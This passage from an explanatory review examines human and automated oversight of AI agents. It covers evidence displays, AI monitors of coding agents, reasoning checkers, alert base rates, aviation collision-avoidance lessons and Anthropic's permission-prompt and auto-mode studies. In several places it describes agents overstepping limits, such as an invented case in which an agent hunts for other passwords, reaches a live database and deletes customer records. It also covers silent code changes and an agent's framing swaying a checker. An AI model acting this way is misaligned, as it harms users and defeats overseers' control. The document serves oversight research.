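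An ordinary link often loses the agent's search settings, such as filters and sort order. In one example from the HANSEL paper, an agent had to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. It applied the student filter and sorted by price, but searched in a different city, Highland Park. Someone who followed an ordinary link might land on the default page and have to reconstruct the search. HANSEL highlights "Highland Park" at the top of the page, where the user can change it. The display also shows when evidence is missing, because an agent that answered from memory leaves no pages to open.

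Fourteen people each checked eight finished tasks, half with HANSEL and half with a standard display of the answer and source links. Both displays included the full list of steps. On tasks they got right, people took 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it. They also found that the work took less effort with HANSEL. They got 46 of 56 tasks right with HANSEL and 42 of 56 without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

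As in the Microsoft studies, better access to evidence saved time more clearly than it improved judgement. HANSEL also missed about 14% of the pages that the researchers had marked as evidence, and it occasionally produced a "quotation" that appeared nowhere on the page, though a user can check the live page and see that the words aren't there.

### Software that looks for decisions worth checking

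Choosing which decisions to show is difficult even for a program with time to read the whole trace. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested eight AI models as monitors of coding agents. The monitor's job was to find a decision that the user ought to know about and to point to the evidence for it. The researchers built three datasets of 100 examples each:

- SpecGAP: the researchers deleted several rules from a project's documentation but left the code that follows them. The monitor has to find rules that the code contains and the documentation doesn't, such as how a test scores unanswered questions.
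- SilentSwap: the researchers made five changes to a project's code that contradict its documentation but pass all its existing tests. In one illustration, a program that should count only exact answers also accepts similar ones.
- FeedbackTrace: these are records of real sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something. The monitor has to identify the decision that the user was about to object to, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up.

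Sun and colleagues also wrote a program that organises the evidence in a session record before the monitor reads it. The program groups each request with the agent's actions and what the agent then reported, and keeps a link to every original entry. Because it follows fixed rules and uses no AI model, it can't invent a link, though it can leave one out.

Organising the evidence helped in most comparisons, but the results were modest. In the real sessions, the best monitors cited at least one correct piece of evidence 61% of the time with organised evidence, up from 55% with the raw record. In SilentSwap, the best monitor scored 0.73 out of 1 for understanding what had changed, and the weakest scored about 0.16.

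Those tests always contained something to find, and the monitors knew it. In a separate test, three of the models had to decide whether there was anything worth telling the user. For the real sessions, the results were as follows, with 50 sessions that deserved a flag and 50 that didn't:

| | Flags with raw record (deserved / needless) | Flags with organised evidence (deserved / needless) | d' (raw, organised) |
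|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% / 88% | 94% / 84% | 0.1, 0.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 50% / 40% | 58% / 30% | 0.3, 0.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% / 36% | 54% / 16% | 0.3, 1.1 |

Luna flagged nearly everything, so its high catch rate means very little. GLM-5.3 did best, but if only 10 in 1,000 sessions contained a decision the user should know about, it would flag about 5 of those sessions and 158 others, and an overseer would soon learn to ignore its flags.

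The researchers also built their method into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and gave it five research tasks with known traps. In one, tests of a connection to an outside service passed only because the program reused an old response. Codex reported the key problem in all five tasks with the added review and in none without it. Each task ran only once with the review and once without, and Codex itself made the judgement both times, so this is a demonstration more than a test. None of this work measured whether people make better decisions when they receive the flags.

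### Inspecting the reasoning

The same difficulties appear in tools that check a model's reasoning text. Chen and colleagues' ReasonDiag splits the text into sentences and identifies the earlier sentences each one relies on. It checks factual claims against web searches and uses a logic program to test whether each conclusion follows from its premises. It shows suspicious sentences in red and draws red arcs to the later sentences that depend on them.

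One participant, a mathematics student, used the tool on a long subtraction problem with 97 reasoning steps. She clicked on the final answer and followed the red line back to its source, where the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing that digit by one. In another case, about baseball statistics, a participant found that the model had introduced a figure with "but I'm not sure" and later treated it as fact without any new evidence. An agent could get into the live database the same way if "this is probably the test login" became "the test login" a few steps later.

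In a test on 13 reasoning texts, ReasonDiag found 80% of the faulty sentences on average, but only 31% of the sentences it marked were faulty. GPT-5 with a simple instruction found 66%, and 43% of the sentences it marked were faulty. The designers preferred to catch more errors because a false mark only takes time to check. That preference is reasonable for someone studying a finished text. Many of the false marks occurred because the tool wrongly marked one early sentence and then also marked the sentences that relied on it.

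Sixteen people tried the tool on two cases and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. Participants said finding a faulty step was easier than explaining what was wrong with it, and that the display became unreadable once too many lines crossed. They had no other display to compare it with, and the researchers didn't report how often or how fast participants found the errors. Users of the reformatted maths solutions described earlier also liked them, but were no more accurate.

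The tool also accepts the written reasoning without checking it. People already misread which steps in such texts led to which others, and a diagram of the logical links between sentences may not show what caused the model's answer.

### From finished tasks to running agents

Only the first Microsoft study had people supervise an agent while it was working. The second and third studies and the HANSEL experiment used finished tasks, and ReasonDiag's users examined finished reasoning. Participants generally took between two and nine minutes to reach a judgement. People needed 130 seconds with HANSEL, more than six times the 20 seconds available before the deletion.

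The designs therefore suit an overseer who has paused the agent, or who is reviewing one stage before the next begins. Reviewing stages is useful because, as Cuadron and Gupta found, an agent that built on an undetected mistake failed its next request about twice as often and rarely repaired the mistake later. Agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their mistakes when an outside check reported only that something had failed, and between a quarter and a half when it named the failing test. So a correction that names the unmet requirement, such as "test database only: not met", would probably help an agent more than "try again".

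Half of the answers in the third Microsoft study and the HANSEL experiment were also wrong, and participants knew their job was to look for errors, so they had more reason to stay alert than most overseers do. Dissanayake and colleagues found some evidence of how quickly alertness fades. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct piece of work came in between. The second group had only six people, so the true difference could be much smaller.

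Some of the findings should still apply during a run. A log that wrongly lists three items in a cart is as misleading then as it is afterwards, and a sensible plan can hide a bad step in either case. People will probably rely on logs and plans even more when they have less time to investigate.

When a requirement list is used to monitor a running agent, the software needs to tie each requirement to the action that depends on it. An unmet requirement to make a backup first is always a failure in a finished task, but during the run it may only mean that the agent hasn't made the backup yet. A display that turns red for every unfinished step would be red for most of the run. A missing backup is harmless while the agent is searching for old records, but becomes a reason to stop the agent when the deletion command is ready.

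Timing matters for automatic reviews as well. The Codex version prompts a review after the agent reads a plan it is about to carry out, and again before the agent finishes its response. In the deletion example, the plan was fine, but the agent switched to a new password halfway through. The second review would come after the customer records were deleted. To catch the mistake in time, a review would have to run when the agent picks up the new password, or at the latest when it issues the command.

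## Repeated alerts, direct commands and automatic stops

A review that runs whenever an agent uses a password or issues a command will mostly check harmless steps. Even an accurate review can raise more false alarms than real ones, and an overseer who has dismissed 50 false alarms may well dismiss a real one. One response is to tell the overseer what to do without explaining why, as cockpit systems do when two planes may be about to collide. Another is to let software stop the action automatically.

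### Why most alerts are false

Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 actions are dangerous, and a detector catches 90% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. It flags 9 of the dangerous actions and about 49 of the 990 harmless ones, so the overseer sees about 58 alerts, of which 9 are real.

This is a fairly good detector. Its d' is 2.9, well above Ana's or Ben's. Most of its alerts are false because dangerous actions are rare:

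share of alerts that are real = (p × H) ÷ [p × H + (1 − p) × F]

Here p is the share of actions that are dangerous. H and F are defined as before, but for the detector's flags instead of an overseer's stops.

| Dangerous actions per 1,000 | H | F | Alerts | Real alerts | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 5% | 58 | 9 | 15% |
| 10 | 99% | 5% | 59 | 10 | 17% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.5% | 14 | 9 | 65% |
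| 1 | 90% | 5% | 51 | 1 | 2% |

Catching more of the dangerous actions barely makes the alerts more believable. Flagging fewer harmless ones makes a big difference.

With the original detector, an overseer who dismissed every alert would be right about 85% of the time. Dismissing an alert also saves effort and usually has no bad consequences, so she learns to keep doing it. This habit is a mistake when the stakes are high, because stopping at every alert is worthwhile if a missed dangerous action does more than about 5.5 times as much harm as a needless stop. Losing a customer database does far more harm than that.

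Pilots near Boston received many needless alerts from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which commands pilots to climb, descend or level off when another plane comes too close. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) reports 1,725 such commands in about 200,000 flight hours, or one every 116 hours. Some came when pilots could already see the other plane and were keeping clear of it, for example while landing on parallel runways.

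When the command was to climb, only 13% of pilots responded as quickly and strongly as the designers had assumed. Another 63% moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and 24% went the opposite way. The radar data don't include the pilots' reasons, but some of those who went the opposite way had probably seen the other plane and judged the command unnecessary, perhaps correctly. Going the opposite way is still dangerous if the other pilot is following a command of their own.

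### The permission-prompt study

Users can take as long as they like to read a command before allowing a coding agent to run it. Yet users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, and 62% have at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for typed system commands. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most prompts with an automatic check by default.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study that compared the two. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published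 counts imply this overlap:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed. If the testers and the check had both reviewed every command and either could block it, the catch rate would have risen from 89.0% for the check alone to 89.6%, so a person clicking through prompts would have added very little as a backup.

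Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's catch rate didn't change. The long run of harmless prompts may have taught testers to approve. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start.

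The study didn't measure how often testers refused harmless commands, so it can't separate sensitivity from response bias. A rough substitute is the 3% of permission requests that Claude Code's users reject. Combining that figure with the testers' 13.6% gives a sensitivity (d') of about 0.8 and a response bias (c) of about 1.5. On this estimate, people were poor at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones and very reluctant to refuse anything.

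Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That is plausible, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, and users may reject one because they have changed their minds about what they want. The figures don't show that people are better at catching dangerous plans than dangerous commands.

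No group of testers in the study saw a prompt designed to explain the command by comparing it with the task, forecasting its result or listing an unmet requirement. The study is strong evidence that routine requests for approval fail, but it doesn't show how people would respond to a prompt such as "Expected: about 300 test records. Selected: 48,000." The testers also had little to lose, because the code wasn't theirs. Someone whose own database was at risk might have read the prompts more carefully.

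Anthropic, which sells the product, also compared real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. The agent took a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users chose the mode themselves, and may have kept manual approval for their riskier work.

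### How the automatic check decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the check. The agent can read files and edit those inside its project freely. For most other actions, a separate AI model first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If the answer is no, the model reasons through the case more carefully before deciding.

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and misses on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. If 10 in 1,000 actions were dangerous, those error rates would give:

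| | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions flagged | Flags per 1,000 actions | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 6.6% | 8.5% | 93 | 9 |
| Both steps | 17% | 0.4% | 12 | 8 |

The second step raises the share of flags that are real from 10% to two thirds, but it lets through about one more dangerous action per 1,000. The miss rates are uncertain because they come from only 52 cases.

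A false alarm is also less disruptive than it would be with a human reviewer. When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds a safer way to continue. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Most false alarms therefore never reach the overseer, so they can't lead her to ignore alarms.

The check receives the user's requests and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier steps. The designers removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't use them to sway the check toward a bad decision. When they restored both the explanations and the results, the check did worse on the 52 real cases. They suspect that a longer record is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more influence. Because they restored both at once, the test doesn't show how much of the decline came from the explanations.

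In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The user is better placed than any software to say what she meant.

The check might well have prevented the deletion in the invented example. That agent got into the live database by searching for other passwords after a login failed, which is one of the actions the check should block.

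### Commands without reasons

The overseer in the deletion example could also get a command with no explanation, such as "Press pause now." If she takes 5 seconds to notice it, 1 to read it and 2 to act, she finishes after 8 seconds. As long as she obeys, she doesn't have to work anything out or make a choice.

TCAS contacts nearby aircraft once a second and estimates how soon each will reach its closest point. It gives a first warning, "traffic, traffic", 20 to 48 seconds before a predicted collision, so that pilots can look for the other plane and prepare. If the danger grows, it gives a spoken command, such as "climb, climb", 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision. A display shows how fast to climb or descend.

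TCAS predicts how much space would be left between the planes if the pilot climbed or descended, and picks the direction that leaves more. It then selects the gentlest manoeuvre that leaves enough space. If both planes have TCAS, the two systems coordinate so that one plane climbs and the other descends.

The calculation assumes that pilots start to respond within five seconds. A plane in level flight then needs about three more seconds to reach the usual commanded rate of 1,500 feet a minute. The whole response takes about eight seconds, which leaves no time to discuss the reason.

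Pilots often don't respond to collision-avoidance commands as the designers assumed. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) analysed radar records of 1,176 commands in busy European airspace. Eight seconds after the command, 38% of pilots were following it correctly by a strict standard. By a standard that allowed for how quickly a plane can change its vertical speed, 55% were following it correctly, and another 31% were moving in the right direction but too weakly. For commands to climb or descend, the share of pilots responding correctly never exceeded 33% by either standard.

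It is less clear how many pilots went the wrong way. *What's going on up there?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) used the strict standard and reported 6% to 20% for climb and descend commands. The later report gives about 5% by the more lenient standard and suggests that the strict one may overcount.

These European flights received one command every 6,567 flight hours, far less often than the flights near Boston, so being interrupted too often can't fully explain the poor responses. Some of the commands may still have been unnecessary. Two thirds were to level off, and such commands often occur when two planes are quickly approaching neighbouring altitudes, even though controllers have separated them properly.

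EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic organisation, and IATA, the airlines' association, surveyed 3,800 pilots. Their summary, *TCAS RA not followed*, reports that pilots didn't follow 15% of commands, mainly because they had seen the other plane. In an experiment in Pritchett and Fleming's *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (2013), a training programme made pilots more likely to comply. Changes to the traffic display had no significant effect, so better information in the cockpit apparently didn't help.

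The commands help even though pilots follow them imperfectly. Michalski and Drozdowski found that planes passed each other with more vertical space when pilots followed the commands. Airbus now offers one function that reduces the number of commands in crowded airspace and another that uses the autopilot and flight guidance to help crews follow them.

Pilots keep the final decision because TCAS can't detect bad weather, high ground or the controller's instructions, so following its command could put the plane in danger of another kind. Pausing a software agent rarely carries that kind of risk. If the evidence of a problem is strong enough for software to tell an overseer to pause the agent, the software can usually pause it automatically.

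### Two conflicting commands

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point over Überlingen, in southern Germany. According to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, a single controller was working two radar screens ten feet apart. Maintenance work had shut down the controller's visual conflict warning and main telephone system.

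Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS commanded them to climb and the DHL crew to descend. One of the Russian pilots pointed out that the system was saying "climb", and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. The Russian crew continued to descend, and the DHL crew obeyed TCAS and descended too. The planes collided, and all 71 people on board died.

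The Russian crew could not tell from a command without a reason which instruction to follow. The controller told them about the other plane 19 seconds before the collision, but said it was ahead and to their right when it was coming from their left. More explanation would have helped only if it had been correct, and the crew had very little time to check it.

The conflict should have been settled before the flight. The Russian jet's operations manual put the controller's instructions first and described TCAS as an additional tool, while DHL's manual clearly required pilots to follow TCAS. The investigators concluded that both crews had followed the procedures they had learned. They also thought TCAS should have priority, because it issues a command only when other ways of keeping planes apart have failed.

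An AI agent can also receive conflicting instructions, for example when its user approves a command while a monitor orders a halt. A rule that the agent obeys the halt until someone has investigated would settle most of these conflicts, because a pause is usually easy to reverse. Everyone involved would need to know the rule beforehand.

TCAS also failed to correct itself. It can reverse a command when a manoeuvre isn't working, but the Russian jet's system kept predicting that the jet would climb as instructed. Kuchar and Drumm describe a proposed change that would make the system check whether a plane is following its command. Software that tells an overseer to press pause needs a similar check. If the agent is still running a few seconds later, the software should stop it.

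### An alert that made people wait

An alert can also make people less likely to intervene. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) asked 24 people to watch videos from three to nine self-driving vehicles at once and call for help if one got stuck. Each video had a timer showing how long the vehicle had been stationary, a short message such as "Stopped In Congestion", and a coloured border. After 10 seconds the border normally turned amber, meaning the vehicle had stopped, probably temporarily.

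In the last event for one vehicle in each trial, the researchers left out the amber alert. People then intervened significantly more often, whether or not a vehicle needed help, although the researchers had expected them to miss more vehicles that did. The alert seems to have changed people's response bias (how readily they intervened) more than their ability to tell which vehicles needed help.

Bogg and Birrell think the amber border reassured people that the vehicle had recognised its situation and that waiting was acceptable. Without it, people may have felt more strongly that they should act the longer a vehicle stood still. This explanation is somewhat uncertain because the alert was missing only in a vehicle's last event, when people may already have been readier to intervene.

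The written messages seem to have mattered even more. People helped 92% of the time when a vehicle asked for help, and left it alone 94% of the time when it didn't. More than half of the needless interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out, when the display didn't show whether the passengers were making progress. Several participants asked for updates or a camera inside the vehicle, which would have given them evidence of progress as well as reassurance.

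Bogg and Birrell recommend a confirming message when a vehicle is performing as expected and no message when it is unsure. This might reduce needless interventions, but it depends on the vehicle's self-assessment being accurate. An AI agent that has mistaken one database for another would still send the confirming message. The overseer also could not tell from silence whether the agent was unsure or the display had failed.

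### The case for automatic checks

The permission-prompt study suggests that software should make most decisions that are needed within seconds. Testers approved most dangerous commands even though the prompts had no time limit, so a 20-second deadline would hardly have helped. An automatic check is as thorough on the thousandth command as on the first. It can also hold a suspicious command until the overseer has read a full explanation.

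On this view, people should make the decisions that software can't. They can set limits in advance, such as which databases an agent may never change, and judge whether a plan serves their purpose. In Claude Code, organisations can add rules for actions the check must never approve. People already reject plans far more often than single commands, though nobody has shown that they reject the right ones.

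Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and concedes that its check is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action. The study gives little idea of how many people review every action this carefully.

### The case for changing how agents involve people

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that the way companies design agents makes people worse at overseeing them. They say agents produce more text than anyone can follow, repeatedly ask for approval, and take over work that would otherwise keep people's skills up. The low catch rate in the permission-prompt study fits this argument and the case for automation equally well, because the study only tested people with the current design and can't show how well they would do with a better one.

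Their argument builds on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared in the rare cases when they have to step in. Automatic checks could make this worse. If the software calls a person only after blocking an agent three times in a row, that person faces a difficult case without having followed the run. After a year of this, they may also have forgotten how to do the task themselves.

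Mitchell and her colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, a tired overseer who approves anything fluent will teach the system to produce confident, simplified plans, which make careful review even less likely. The worry is reasonable, though they present it as a risk, not as something they have measured.

They propose changes both to the agents and to the organisations that use them:

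- Ask overseers to record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation.
- Group related actions into one review, and let software check whatever doesn't need human judgement.
- Plant known errors to see whether overseers still catch them, and give a break or more training to those who don't.
- Rotate overseers between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI.

Mitchell and her colleagues acknowledge that some of these have drawbacks. Measuring how long people take to review something is a form of workplace surveillance, and employers could use the results to judge the reviewers' performance. Users may also dislike systems that make them think harder.

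Mitchell and her colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show they will adapt to agents, because a search engine only returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent acts, and its overseer has to keep track of a plan as it unfolds. They agree that better tools are part of the answer, but point out that overseers need attention and skill to use explanations, and heavy use of AI may erode both, so even a better display can't make up for an overseer who is exhausted or doesn't know the job.

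Much of the evidence for skill loss comes from other kinds of automation, studies of chatbots and users' own reports, so it is uncertain how quickly people who oversee agents lose their skills. There is also little direct evidence that the proposed remedies work for people overseeing agents. The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues is somewhat encouraging because participants fixed more hidden defects after seeing their results, but they had also had more practice by then.

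The two positions overlap, since Mitchell and her colleagues also want automatic checks and limits on what agents may do without approval. They differ from advocates of automation mainly in how much they expect of the remaining human overseers and how much effort they think companies should put into keeping those overseers capable.

To test whether that effort is worthwhile, researchers could let an automatic check handle routine commands and show people only a few uncertain ones, with a designed explanation and feedback on planted errors. The most useful measure would be how many of the check's misses people catch, as long as they don't refuse many harmless commands. In the permission-prompt study, people caught 6 of 116 such misses. If better design had raised that to half, people and software together would have caught about 94% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89% for the software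 alone.
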